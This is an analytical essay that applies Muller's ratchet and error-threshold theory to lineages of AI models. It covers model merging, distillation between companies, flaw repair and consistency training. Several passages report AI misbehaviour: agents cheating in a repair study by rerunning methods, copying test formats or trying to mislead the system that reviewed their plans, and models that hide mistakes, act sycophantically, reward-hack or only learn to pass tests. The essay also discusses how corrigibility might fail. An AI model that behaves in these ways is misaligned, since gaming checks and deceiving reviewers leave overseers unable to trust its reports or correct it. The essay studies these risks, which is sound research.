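On the easy tasks, the merged models beat every parent, and only they were competent at all three kinds of task. With the smallest base model, the advantage was clearest for a method that first drops changes on which the parents conflict. Plain averaging beat every parent in only four of the five runs, which could be chance. On the hard tasks, averaging weakened each specialist's skill so much that the merged model only matched the best parent. An unrelated base model with 1.7 billion weights gave similar results, except that on hard tasks the averaged model was worse than the best specialist in every run.

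On hard tasks, making several merges and keeping the best one beat a merge with proportions fixed in advance in every run, including one in which the fixed merge failed badly. Like any choice between candidates, this method does not protect against a flaw that the tests miss.

Disagreement between models about how to answer the same question damaged merges most. When Gilestro trained two image classifiers to give conflicting labels to more and more of the same images, the accuracy of the merged model fell from 0.97 to 0.03. Two language models trained to follow opposite conventions on ambiguous questions each scored between 0.23 and 0.25 on those questions, while their mergers scored between 0.02 and 0.16. Longer training on separate tasks did not cause this kind of damage.

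Merging a flawed model with a sound one may not remove the flaw. If one model admits its mistakes and the other hides them, the two answer the same questions in opposite ways. The merged model might behave like the sound parent, or it might behave worse than either parent. Gilestro's experiments measured whether skills survive merging, not how often a harmful behaviour disappears.

Developers can look for conflict between models before merging them. In 39 pairs of specialist models, the pairs that gave different answers to the same questions more often tended to lose more accuracy when merged (a rank correlation of 0.45). The distance between their weights did not predict the loss.

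### Six generations of merging

Gilestro also followed three lineages for six generations, all starting from the same base model with 1.5 billion weights. In each generation, every lineage learned one new skill from 300 examples and practised its earlier skills on 150 more. The lineages learned the same six skills in different orders, so at first each had skills that the others lacked, but by the last generation all three had learned all six. The table gives the average accuracy on the six skills at the end.

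| Rule for merging | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.80 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged parent | 0.79 |
| Merge for the first generations, then stop | 0.79 |
| Always merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations back | 0.66 |
| Always merge with another lineage | 0.27 |

Lineages that had to merge with another lineage performed about as well as those that never merged for three generations, but then their scores fell from 0.65 to 0.27. Lineages that could choose whether to merge had an early lead, 0.68 against 0.60, because they could get skills from one another before learning them independently, but the lead had disappeared by the fifth generation. They refused 44% of merges at first and all of them by the end.

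The cause of the collapse is unclear. Two of the six skills required conflicting answer formats, "yes/no" and "1/2", and such conflicts make each merge more damaging. But when Gilestro postponed both skills to the last two generations, the collapse still began in the fourth generation. The number of skills per model and the total amount of training rose together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

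This study used only one base model, three training runs for each rule and six generations. It is evidence against routine merging, but it provides little evidence about whether careful merging would help a frontier company. It also did not test repair, because the lineages received useful skills each generation but no supply of harmful mutations for merging to remove.

### Distillation between companies

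Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, gives developers more control over what they borrow, because they choose the questions and can discard unwanted answers. It also works between companies that would never share their weights, as a dispute between the United States and China has shown.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, mostly about programming and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during this campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

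In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. It names twelve American models, from four companies, as sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3. These cannot all be sources for the original R1, which came out in early 2025, because they include GPT-5, which was released that August. DeepSeek may have used the later models for updates.

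China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the next day. A spokesperson called them groundless and accused Washington of a double standard, saying that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate and says leading companies routinely distil their own models into smaller ones. It objects to competitors who break its terms of use and regional restrictions.

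Sources also disagree about how much Chinese models have gained from American ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report that draws on more than 300 Chinese documents, quotes both sides. A US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Counts of accounts and exchanges cannot settle the dispute because they do not measure how much the new models learned from the text exchanged.

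Developers can select which of another model's answers to train on. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train one of Alibaba's models. Alibaba's researchers refined and scored answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4o before training smaller models on them. A developer can thus take programming skill from one company's model and mathematics from another's, and reject any answer that fails a check.

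Selection of this kind can lose good qualities as well as flaws. Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to retain the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute, but the reasoning is sound, because a student model trained only on answers to programming questions sees few examples of when to refuse. Distillation therefore repairs a lineage only in the ways the borrower cares about.

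Some flaws may also pass to the student model. The US agencies advise companies that suspect distillation to alter their answers subtly, so that the copies are worth less. They also say that Chinese developers have systems for detecting such countermeasures. An undetected alteration would become a new flaw in the student. Hidden traits are a smaller danger between companies, because subliminal learning has mostly failed when teacher and student had different base models. A teacher that grades answers may have more influence. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude score answers against rubrics, which would make Claude a designing parent of DeepSeek's models as well as a copied one.

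Heavy borrowing can also make a lineage dependent on its donors. The Shanghai researchers warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs. Singhal and colleagues report something similar in the virus Φ6. Populations that evolved for 250 generations with several viruses in each cell became better at sharing cells but did poorly when they infected cells alone.

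### Code, methods and pooled data

Code is the easiest thing to borrow piece by piece, because people can read and test each piece separately. Suppose one company's data filter wrongly deletes medical text, and another's training program cuts off the end of every document. A developer with access to both companies' code can combine the second company's filter with the first company's training program and get neither fault, much as the virus Φ6 does with its genome segments. A team that writes its own program from a published method also avoids copying the original program's bugs, although it will copy any mistake in the method itself.

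Components combined from different systems must still work together. A training setting that suits one design may badly degrade another, just as recombination can break up a set of genes that work well together. Developers can test a combination before they use it, whereas an organism's offspring inherit theirs untested.

Training data is also separable, since a developer can keep one document and delete another. But whether pooling text from several models helps depends on how the developer pools it. Suppose ten models have similar abilities, and only one still mentions a certain rare fact, in one answer out of 100,000. The table gives the chance that the fact appears at least once in the successor's training set.

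| How the developer builds the training set | Chance that it contains the fact |
|---|---|
| 10,000 answers from one model, picked at random | about 1% |
| 10,000 answers, 1,000 from each model | about 1% |
| 100,000 answers, 10,000 from each model | about 10% |

Spreading the same number of answers over ten models guarantees that the right model contributes, but its contribution is a tenth as large, so the two effects cancel. Gilestro proves this for any number of parents, provided the item is rare enough. The remedy is to keep the version of each item from the parent that has it most strongly, which requires knowing which parent that is.

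### Flaws that the parents share

None of these methods can remove a flaw that all the parents have. The averaging formula keeps everything in W at full strength, including the base model's flaws. Developers usually merge models with a common base, because separately trained networks arrange their internal units differently and average badly unless somebody first realigns them. Models that are easy to merge are therefore likely to share many flaws. Comparing the parents' answers doesn't reveal these flaws, since two models with the same flaw agree.

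Gilestro gives a formula for how often a set of parents contains at least one copy of an item, and it works equally well for the sound version of some behaviour. If each of N parents has the sound version with probability q, and the correlation between parents is ρ, the chance that at least one has it is

ρq + (1 − ρ)(1 − (1 − q)^N)

With q at 50% and independent parents, four parents give a 94% chance and ten give 99.9%. If the correlation is 0.5, four parents give 72% and ten give 75%, and the chance never exceeds 75% however many parents there are. Models from different companies make correlated errors, so borrowing from more companies soon stops helping. Distillation probably makes this worse, because models distilled from the same few American models may acquire the same flaws.

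### Going back to a saved model

A developer who saves a copy of each model can go back to any of them, which almost no organism can do. Microbes are a partial exception, since researchers can freeze and later revive them, but that takes a laboratory. In nature, some plants leave seeds in the soil that sprout years later and breed with later generations. In the simulations of gene transfer between bacteria, old DNA was a useful archive only if it took more than about 1,000 generations to break down, which is unrealistic in nature. Saved weights do not decay as long as somebody keeps an intact copy.

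Returning to an earlier version restores its weights exactly, which removes every flaw introduced into them since, but it does not undo changes outside the weights. If the latest model learned to hide its mistakes because of a faulty grader, the company must also repair or replace the grader and remove any text that model wrote from the training data.

Returning to a saved version loses the progress made since then, including repairs to older flaws. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually goes six months between major releases and expects this to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. Going back two releases could therefore erase up to a year of work now, or two years or more without that access. The real loss would be smaller, because the staff would still have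 the code, the data and what they had learned.

Developers can often reduce the loss by undoing only the harmful change. With code, they can revert one edit and keep the later ones, unless those depend on it. A LoRA adapter stored separately from the base model is also easy to remove, but removing it discards everything else the model learned in that round. Changes made by full training are harder to separate. Developers would have to return to the version before the bad data and repeat the later training without it.

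Another compromise is to merge the present model with an old one. In Gilestro's six-generation experiment, merging with the ancestor from three generations back scored 0.66, compared with 0.27 for merging with another lineage and 0.80 for never merging. The ancestor had no conflicting conventions and lacked only what its descendant had learned since, but merging with it still lost the lineage some of its skills. Averaging with an ancestor would also only weaken a recent flaw, whereas a full return would remove it.

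All of this requires the developers to know which version was sound. Once they have a test for a flaw, the search can be quick. Suppose a company has 64 saved versions, the oldest sound and the newest flawed, and the flaw never disappears once it has arisen. The company can find the first flawed version in six tests by repeatedly testing the middle of the range that could contain it. If the flaw causes one failure in 100,000 uses, each test needs about 300,000 trials, so the whole search needs about 1.8 million. An old model may also carry a flaw that doesn't show under the test conditions, as the owl-loving models did, and the company would then return to a version that only looks sound.

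If nobody has noticed the flaw, the company has no reason to return to an earlier version and no way to choose one. The oldest model has had the least time to acquire flaws, but it is the least capable and lacks every later repair. If the flaw came from web text used in the first main training run, every saved version may have it.

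## Whether Muller's ratchet applies

Developers who know about a flaw can return to a version without it or repair the current one. The argument that Muller's ratchet still applies to AI lineages needs four premises:

1. Each generation adds new flaws.
2. A lineage can lose its least flawed version.
3. Nobody can rebuild that version afterwards.
4. Selection is too weak to prevent the loss.

Even if all four are true, the ratchet may turn too slowly to matter. Loewe and Lamatsch complain that most predictions about the ratchet in asexual species were only verbal arguments. Some researchers assumed that the ratchet could drive any species to extinction if it lacked recombination and had enough mildly harmful mutations, but they did not check whether the species had existed for long enough. A frontier AI lineage has had at most about nine generations, so the rates matter here too.

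### Language models that copied themselves

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which something like the biological process occurred. Each organism was a language model that wrote a string of 2,030 bytes. Most of the string (1,430 bytes) was code for making offspring, including a line that randomly changed the offspring's weights. The rest controlled how the organism did a simple task.

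The researchers started 100 populations from each of four ancestors, which differed only in mutation rate, and ran them for up to 5,000 generations. Among organisms that remained viable, average accuracy at the task rose from 50% to between 57% and 60%, then stalled. Viability fell, and faster at higher mutation rates. At the highest rate, most populations died out in what the paper calls a mutational meltdown, because mutations that broke the copying code accumulated faster than selection removed them.

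Twelve populations at the highest mutation rate survived because their weights stopped changing. Nearly all their viable organisms wrote the same two extra characters in the line of code that mutates the weights, and for 20 generations every offspring had the same weights as its parent. When the researchers gave offspring with unchanged weights a fitness of zero, all 80 new populations died out.

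The organisms used to study Muller's ratchet copied themselves and mutated at random, and no engineer restored a working ancestor or repaired harmful mutations. Companies that build frontier models control how their models are copied, changed, restored and repaired, so the ratchet's premises need to be tested separately for those lineages.

### New flaws and lost versions

The premise that each generation adds flaws is the safest of the four, because developers build a successor to change something. Harris stresses that these changes are deliberate, but a deliberate change can still damage behaviour that nobody measured. The premise concerns only new flaws, so it can hold even if developers remove old flaws faster than new ones arrive and the successor has fewer flaws than its parent.

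A lineage of AI systems can also lose its least flawed version, much more easily than a population of bacteria can. In Haigh's model, a large undamaged class disappears only after an unlikely run of bad luck, but an AI company that keeps one parent per generation can lose the best version at any step. Suppose new flaws that no test reveals arise independently, at an average of one per candidate. Of 100 candidates, about 37 will have no new flaw, but the developers can't tell which. The candidate they keep has a 63% chance of carrying at least one new flaw, so the ratchet clicks in nearly two generations out of three.

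A company that saves every model's weights can restore an old version, but it would lose the abilities that only the new version has. If a flaw arrived in the same training run as a new skill in chemistry, no version has ever had the skill without the flaw, so the company cannot get one by going back to earlier weights.

### Rebuilding a sound version

Bacteria can rarely undo a harmful mutation because they can reverse it only by chance. Other mutations that compensate for the harm improve the odds somewhat. *Muller's ratchet with compensatory mutations* (Pfaffelhuber, Staab and Wakolbinger, 2011) cites a virus that infects bacteria, in which about nine mutations within the same gene could offset a given harmful one.

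AI developers can correct a known flaw deliberately instead of waiting for a lucky change. If they know that a model agrees with users' mistakes, they can write training examples that correct the habit, fix the grader that rewarded it, or return to a model from before it appeared. The ratchet's premise that nobody can rebuild a sound version is therefore false for known flaws. Developers may still leave a known flaw in place because removing it would take time or make the model less capable, but they can reverse that decision.

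Neither remedy works on a flaw that nobody has detected, so the premise holds for such a flaw as long as it stays undetected. In biology, by contrast, the loss is permanent whether or not anyone notices it.

Gilestro compares the ratchet to model collapse, but this gives only limited support for applying the ratchet to AI systems. In one simulation, a population adopted its own collapsed output as its new reference and never recovered the items it had lost, whatever real data it received afterwards. The population did not acquire harmful changes, however, and Gilestro states that the simulation reproduces the ratchet's irreversibility but that "the mutational mechanism of the ratchet is not modelled".

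The simulation shows one way a company could make a loss permanent. If the company graded each new model against the previous model's answers, a fact the previous model had forgotten would no longer count as missing. The company would need a standard from outside the lineage to discover the loss.

### Weak selection and misdirected selection

Whether selection is too weak to remove a flaw also depends on whether tests detect it. Selection can be strong against a flaw that lowers test scores, but it does not act on one that leaves them unchanged.

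Selection can also favour a flaw, either directly because the flaw raises scores or indirectly because it is inherited along with a trait that does. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) examines the indirect route. Each belief in the simulation has a true value and a separate signal that an alignment test measures. Connections between beliefs had little effect on their own, but when mutations were added, beliefs that tested badly could spread by being connected to beliefs that tested well. An AI company might encounter this effect, which geneticists call linkage, if a dataset teaches a model both to be polite and to hide its mistakes, because picking the politest candidate would also select for the dishonesty.

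Improving the simulated population's ability to detect true value reduced both deceptive beliefs and fitness, and the paper calls this an economically destructive choice. A company under commercial pressure might therefore avoid tests that would reveal undetected flaws.

All four premises can therefore hold for undetected flaws, but the last two fail for flaws that developers can find and are willing to repair. The total number of flaws depends on how many of each kind appear and how quickly developers remove them.

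### A model of introduction and repair

Call the number of flaws in a system its load. Suppose U new flaws arise in each generation, and developers remove each existing flaw with probability r. On average,

next load = (1 − r) × present load + U

The load stops changing when removals equal arrivals, which happens at U/r. If r is zero, the load grows by U every generation.

The following numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured U or r for a frontier lineage. Suppose each generation adds nine detectable flaws and one undetectable flaw, and r is 0.5 for the detectable ones. Starting from zero, the detectable load rises to 9, 13.5 and about 16 over the first three generations, then levels off at 18. The undetectable load keeps growing by one per generation. Undetectable flaws are only a tenth of new flaws, but they make up a third of the total load after nine generations and more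 than half after 20.

Slow repair can look much like no repair in a short lineage. If r is 0.1 and each generation adds nine detectable flaws, the load would eventually level off at 90, but after nine generations it would be about 55 and still rising. A stable load can also be dangerous, because every flaw counts equally in the model, while one of the 18 might be far more dangerous than the other 17 together.

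In the model, an AI lineage could also recover after a long decline. Suppose that in the twentieth generation somebody invents a test that reveals all 20 previously undetectable flaws and new ones of the same kind. With r at 0.5, that part of the load falls to 11 in the next generation and 6.5 in the one after, and eventually settles at 2.

Pfaffelhuber and colleagues studied the population-genetic version of this model, in which selection acts at the same time as repair. In a very large population, when all the rates are small, the average load settles at

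U / (r + s)

With no repair this is Haigh's U/s, and with no selection it is U/r. Repair and selection are interchangeable in the formula, but in simulations of finite populations repair worked better. Repair can remove a mutation that every individual has, but selection can't, because it needs differences between individuals. When an AI company builds each generation from a single parent, all the candidates share the flaws they inherited from it, so selecting among them does little to remove those flaws.

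In one simulation by Pfaffelhuber and colleagues, with 1,000 individuals, U at 0.1 and s at 0.03, the ratchet clicked about 5.7 times in 1,000 generations without repair. They then gave each mutation a 1 in 10,000 chance of disappearing per generation. Even this rare repair slowed the accumulation, and it would eventually halt it, because the number of repairs rises with the load. The load at which accumulation stops may be too high for the population to survive, however, and in this simulation it was far above the 3.3 mutations predicted for an infinite population.

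The same mathematics covers changes that selection favours. If each change gives its carriers an advantage of a, the load settles at U/(r − a) when a is less than r, and otherwise grows without limit. Pfaffelhuber and colleagues derived this for beneficial mutations, but it also applies to flaws that raise test scores. With U at 0.1 and r at 0.05, the load would be 2 if the flaws were neutral and 5 if each gave an advantage of 0.03. With an advantage of 0.05, repair could no longer limit the load.

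### Flaws that cause more flaws

So far U has been constant. If AI systems design their successors, a flawed designer may introduce more flaws than a sound one. Suppose each flaw in the designer causes c extra flaws in the successor. The extra flaws partly cancel the effect of repair, and the load settles at

U / (r − c)

if c is less than r. Once c reaches r, the load grows without limit. The table uses nine new flaws per generation and an r of 0.5.

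| Extra flaws caused by each flaw (c) | Load after 3 generations | After 9 | After 20 | Eventual load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 0.25 | 21 | 33 | 36 | 36 |
| 0.4 | 24 | 55 | 79 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 81 | 180 | no limit |
| 0.6 | 30 | 122 | 515 | no limit |

After three generations, a lineage that will level off at 90 is hard to distinguish from one that will get worse indefinitely, so developers would do better to estimate c directly. They could give several copies of a model different known flaws, have each copy build a small successor, and compare these successors with one built by an unaltered copy.

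Undetectable flaws are more sensitive to this feedback because r is zero for them, so any c above zero leads to accelerating growth. With one new undetectable flaw per generation and c at 0.1, the load after 20 generations would be about 57 instead of 20. This assumes that the extra flaws are also undetectable. If tests reveal some of them, they could lead developers to the original flaw.

The evidence on c is mixed. When Askin and colleagues used a misaligned model to grade every word a student model wrote, the student became misaligned too. This suggests that a designer's flaws can spread strongly under extreme conditions. When Roe and colleagues repeatedly trained models on their own output but restarted each round from the original weights, most traits persisted or faded. Neither experiment had one model design another from start to finish.

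The feedback also differs from mutational meltdown in biology, which works by shrinking the population. Flaws in an AI lineage do not automatically reduce the number of candidates a company builds, and a company would notice if its model became too poor to produce a working successor. The equivalent danger for AI is that a lineage keeps producing capable models while their hidden flaws accumulate.

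### How well AI can repair known failures

The most direct evidence on r comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In the study, AI agents looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). For each kind, the target was a small open model.

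Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained the target for about 30 minutes on one chip, received its scores on three to five safety tests, and tried again. The agents never saw the test questions and could not train the target on answers from a stronger model. A method failed if it significantly reduced general ability. The main score measured what share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closed. It was combined across tests so that failing to improve on any one gave a score of zero.

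For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a further test kept secret from the agents. The chosen methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and almost always reduced the misbehaviour in automated audits that used conversations designed to provoke it. Methods that the agents developed against only one test did not generalise this way, which suggests that a repair aimed at a single test may leave the underlying flaw in place.

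For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest.

In two runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. If we treat this as an r of about 0.25, a lineage that gains nine new flaws per generation would level off at 36 flaws. This is a rough conversion because r is the chance of removing a flaw altogether, while these methods made bad behaviour less frequent. A company could also train for far longer than half an hour on each repair.

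Another trial was closer to what happens in a real lineage. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its normal alignment training. In about 60 hours, it tested over 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. So a somewhat weaker model could do much of the repair on a stronger one, at least for the ten failures the audit measured. Chen and colleagues did not test whether such repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a repaired model in a lineage would normally go through.

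The agents also cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, they resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In some, they copied the format of the tests or tried to mislead the system that reviewed their plans. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. Chen and colleagues caution that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

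They also warn that the approach cannot work when a failure is unknown or too rare to measure. A failure might be so minor in today's models that nobody builds a test for it, and then become dangerous in a more capable successor. Other failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, which would make each repair slow to test. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model on the history of earlier generations to predict which failures the next will have. If this worked, it would move some flaws from the undetected group to the detected one, though frontier lineages have so far had few generations to learn from.

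### When training entrenches a flaw

Some training methods can make an existing flaw worse. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) studies methods that teach a model to agree with itself, for example by giving the same answer to differently worded questions. These methods are cheap because they use the model's own outputs instead of answers written by people.

The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, fine-tuned 108 open models to each have one of four flaws, then applied seven consistency methods in 602 runs. The table shows how often the flaw decreased across the methods, and the average change under one of the stronger methods, which trains the model's internal activity to stay the same when a prompt contains a misleading cue.

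| Flaw | Share of runs in which it decreased | Average change with the internal-activity method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | down 55 percentage points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | down 17 points |
| Reliance on misleading patterns in data | 50% | up 10 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | up 19 points |

Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy got worse because it is a stable habit. A sycophantic model gives much the same praise and agreement however a question is worded, so training for consistency reinforces it. Reward hacking took many forms and was easier to disrupt. Africa and Mani did not test models that deliberately deceive their developers, but they expect such deception to be stable too. If so, consistency training could strengthen one of the flaws developers most need to remove.

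Training that removes one flaw can also introduce another. Before consistency training, the altered models almost never complied with harmful requests in a standard test, scoring an average of 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Afterward the average was 0.113, and the score had risen in 489 of 494 runs. In the model of introduction and repair, this side effect adds to U even when the training raises r for its target.

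Consistency training raised sycophancy by about 20 points in Llama base models but had practically no effect on versions that had already learned to follow instructions. Earlier studies found that it reduces sycophancy, but they used models whose answers were mostly sound to begin with. The training seems to strengthen whichever habit is already dominant. The flaws studied here were artificial, and other AI models judged many of the answers.

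These findings are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues, whose agents also relied heavily on the target model's own outputs. About 74% of their methods used such text, and 98% of the sycophancy methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The important difference is that the methods were selected using tests independent of the model. Self-generated training data can therefore repair a flaw if something outside the model identifies the good answers. Without such a check, r can be negative for a stable flaw, meaning that each round of training makes the flaw worse.

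### Christiano's argument for self-correction

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Corrigibility* (2017) that a lineage could be self-correcting. He calls a system corrigible if it helps people find and fix mistakes in it, keeps them informed about what it does, and leaves them in effective control. Most agents would prefer successors that share their own preferences, so an agent whose preferences were a distorted version of its overseer's would pass on the distortion. A corrigible agent would instead prefer successors that share the overseer's preferences. It may know those preferences only roughly, but it knows the overseer would want the approximation to improve.

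If this is correct, developers do not have to get the first system exactly right. Any system that is corrigible enough will help build more corrigible successors, and small errors will shrink over the generations. Christiano describes this as a broad "basin of attraction".

The model of introduction and repair can have such a basin if flawed designers are worse at repair. Suppose r is 0.5 for a flawless designer and falls by 0.005 for each flaw. With nine new flaws per generation, a lineage that starts with fewer than about 76 flaws will settle at about 24. One that starts with more will get steadily worse, because flaws arrive faster than its designers remove them. But if each flaw lowers r by 0.01, there is no basin, and even a lineage that starts without flaws deteriorates indefinitely. So the argument depends on how much a typical flaw reduces the ability or willingness to repair, which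 Christiano does not estimate.

Christiano acknowledges several weaknesses. Gradual drift can be corrected only while it is too small to destroy corrigibility itself, and some changes that look small could destroy it at once. A system that cooperates only because doing so serves its own goals could become an adversary after its values diverge slightly. Corrigibility learned in training may also fail in unfamiliar situations, as any learned behaviour can.

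*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, an essay from 2025, turns that last weakness into the main objection. It argues that testing and fixing will quickly deal with every detectable problem and then "run out of fuel". The essay compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test a new design only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests will reveal leaks, but the builders need a theory of waves and corrosion to predict the rest. An AI system that has redesigned itself over many research projects may face conditions as different from its original tests as the ocean is from the lake. A corrigible system would want to warn its developers about flaws that those conditions will expose, but, like them, it would have to guess at the flaws.

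The essay also points out that training against an observed fault may only teach the model to pass the test. In the earlier illustration, developers removed 162 detectable flaws over 20 generations. If one in ten of those repairs had merely hidden the flaw, the repairs would have raised the final number of undetectable flaws from 20 to about 36.

Defenders of gradual improvement reply that every flaw developers find and fix still improves the odds. The essay's author accepts this but says the benefit soon levels off, as it does in the model once the detectable load has settled. The author's much stronger conclusion, that the gradual approach is almost certain to fail, rests on the author's own rough estimates of how many hidden faults could pass every test, which no experiment has measured.

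One reader of the essay asked why a system could not notice a problem as it began and report it while still willing to help. The author agreed that this could happen when a change is gradual, for example as a system slowly comes to understand more than its overseer. But the author expects most of the important changes to be sudden, as when a person examines an old habit and immediately stops endorsing it. Other commenters replied that people often change deep beliefs in stages, with periods of doubt. If AI systems change similarly and report their doubts honestly, developers would have some time to act before the system stopped cooperating.

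## Whether an error threshold applies

Muller's ratchet slows as a population grows, but beyond the error threshold, selection cannot keep the best sequence even in an infinite population. An AI lineage past this threshold would lose its best design no matter how many candidates its developers built, unless they copied designs more accurately or selected more strongly.

Eigen's condition for keeping the best sequence is σe^(−uL) > 1, where σ is its advantage, u the error rate per site and L the number of sites. He assumed that every individual is a sequence of the same fixed length, that errors occur independently and at the same rate at each site, that one best sequence has a constant advantage over all others, and that copying and selection repeat for many generations. In *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics*, Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina (2026) regard the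 assumptions about length and errors as Eigen's key contribution, because a theory that allows any pattern of mutation gives no concrete results.

### Exact copies of the weights

A file of weights has a fixed number of sites, but computers copy it exactly, so u is practically zero. The term e^(−uL) is then practically 1, and the condition reduces to σ > 1, which any advantage satisfies.

*Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence* (2026) rewrites Eigen's condition as a ratio, uL/ln σ, that must stay below 1, where u is the error rate per site, L is the number of sites and σ is the relative fitness of the original sequence. Molecules that copy themselves without proofreading get between one site in 100 and one in 1,000 wrong, which limits them to roughly 100 to 1,000 sites. A model with 100 billion weights and a 2% advantage would need an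 error rate below about 2 in 10 trillion per weight. With exact copying, the ratio is zero for a model of any size, so a company can run millions of copies, and copies of those copies, without approaching the threshold.

### Redesign has no fixed sequence

Whether redesign has an error threshold is harder to determine, because developers intend a successor to differ from its parent. Neither the number of sites, L, nor the mutation rate per site, u, has a clear meaning for redesign, whether we count weights or design choices as the sites.

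The errors are not independent, which can change the threshold substantially. Suppose each successor has one new flaw on average. If flaws arise independently, about 37% of successors have no new flaws, and the best design needs about a 2.7-fold advantage (1/0.37) to persist. If one training run in ten introduces ten flaws and the others introduce none, 90% of successors have no new flaws, and the best design needs only a 1.11-fold advantage (1/0.9).

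A constant advantage is also unlikely, because competitors improve. Wilke points out that the theory's conclusions fail when a variant's fitness depends on how common the other variants are. This happens whenever a company grades new models with its existing ones, because a candidate's score then depends on which models are already in use.

The threshold also describes a population's long-run composition, but a frontier lineage has had at most about nine generations. A lineage this short would look much the same just above the threshold as just below it. If σe^(−uL) were 0.9, slightly beyond the threshold, the best design would still be 39% as common after nine generations as an inferior line that had started at the same size.

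In small populations, Eigen's formula can be wrong even for ordinary sequences. *Critical population and error threshold on the sharp peak landscape* (Cerf, 2018) shows that the population must also be large relative to L, because otherwise chance eliminates the best sequence and the population takes far too long to produce it again. For DNA with 10,000 sites and σ = 10, the minimum is about 6,000 individuals even when errors are very rare. *Stochastic Multistability of Clonallike States in the Eigen Model* (2025) likewise finds that the threshold can be far from Eigen's value if the population is too small for the genome's length. A company with 100 candidates could not rely on Eigen's figure even if it knew L and u.

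*Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) proposes a version of the error threshold that doesn't use L or u. It starts from the Price equation, in which average fitness stops changing when the variance in fitness, which measures how much selection can gain, equals the average fitness lost to mutation, with more weight on parents that leave more offspring. But the two quantities are equal whenever average fitness is steady, so the equation cannot locate a threshold. With σ at 10, Eigen's threshold comes when a tenth of copies are accurate, yet the quantities are already equal when half the copies are accurate (both are 20) and when a fifth are (both are 8). The equation is still useful for thinking about redesign, because it shows that if developers' changes raise fitness on average, selection has no loss to offset.

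### Landscapes without a sharp threshold

Even with fixed sequences and independent errors, whether a threshold exists depends on the fitness landscape, which assigns a fitness to every possible sequence. Eigen's landscape has a single peak at the best sequence. In an additive landscape, each further error lowers fitness by the same amount, and Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov (2013) show in *Linear algebra of the permutation invariant Crow-Kimura model of prebiotic evolution* that there is no sharp transition.

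Haigh's model of the ratchet is the equivalent for separate generations, since each mutation multiplies fitness by the same factor. In an infinite population, the share of individuals without mutations is e^(−U/s). The table compares this share when each mutation halves fitness with the share of the best sequence on a single peak where σ = 10.

| Average new errors per offspring | Best sequence's share, single peak | Share without errors, each error halving fitness |
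|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% | 37% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% |
| 2 | 4% | 2% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.005% |

In the last column, the share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and no particular error rate marks a collapse. The loss can still be just as serious in practice, since a design with a share of 0.005% is of little use.

The 2013 paper also notes that the transition on a single peak is perfectly sharp only for infinitely long sequences, and that researchers define the threshold in conflicting ways. It favors placing the threshold where the population has spread almost evenly over all possible sequences. On every landscape, the population reaches that state at a high enough error rate, though not always suddenly.

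Biologists have also disagreed about whether an error threshold can exist when some mutations are lethal. Wilke argued that it cannot, relying on a proof in which each type can mutate only to the next type in a chain. Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2007), in *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants*, replied that real sequences can change at many sites at once. When they allowed this, a landscape that otherwise had no threshold gained one if most mutants were lethal. The dispute matters for software because, as Harris points out, nearly all possible programs crash or run forever without a result.

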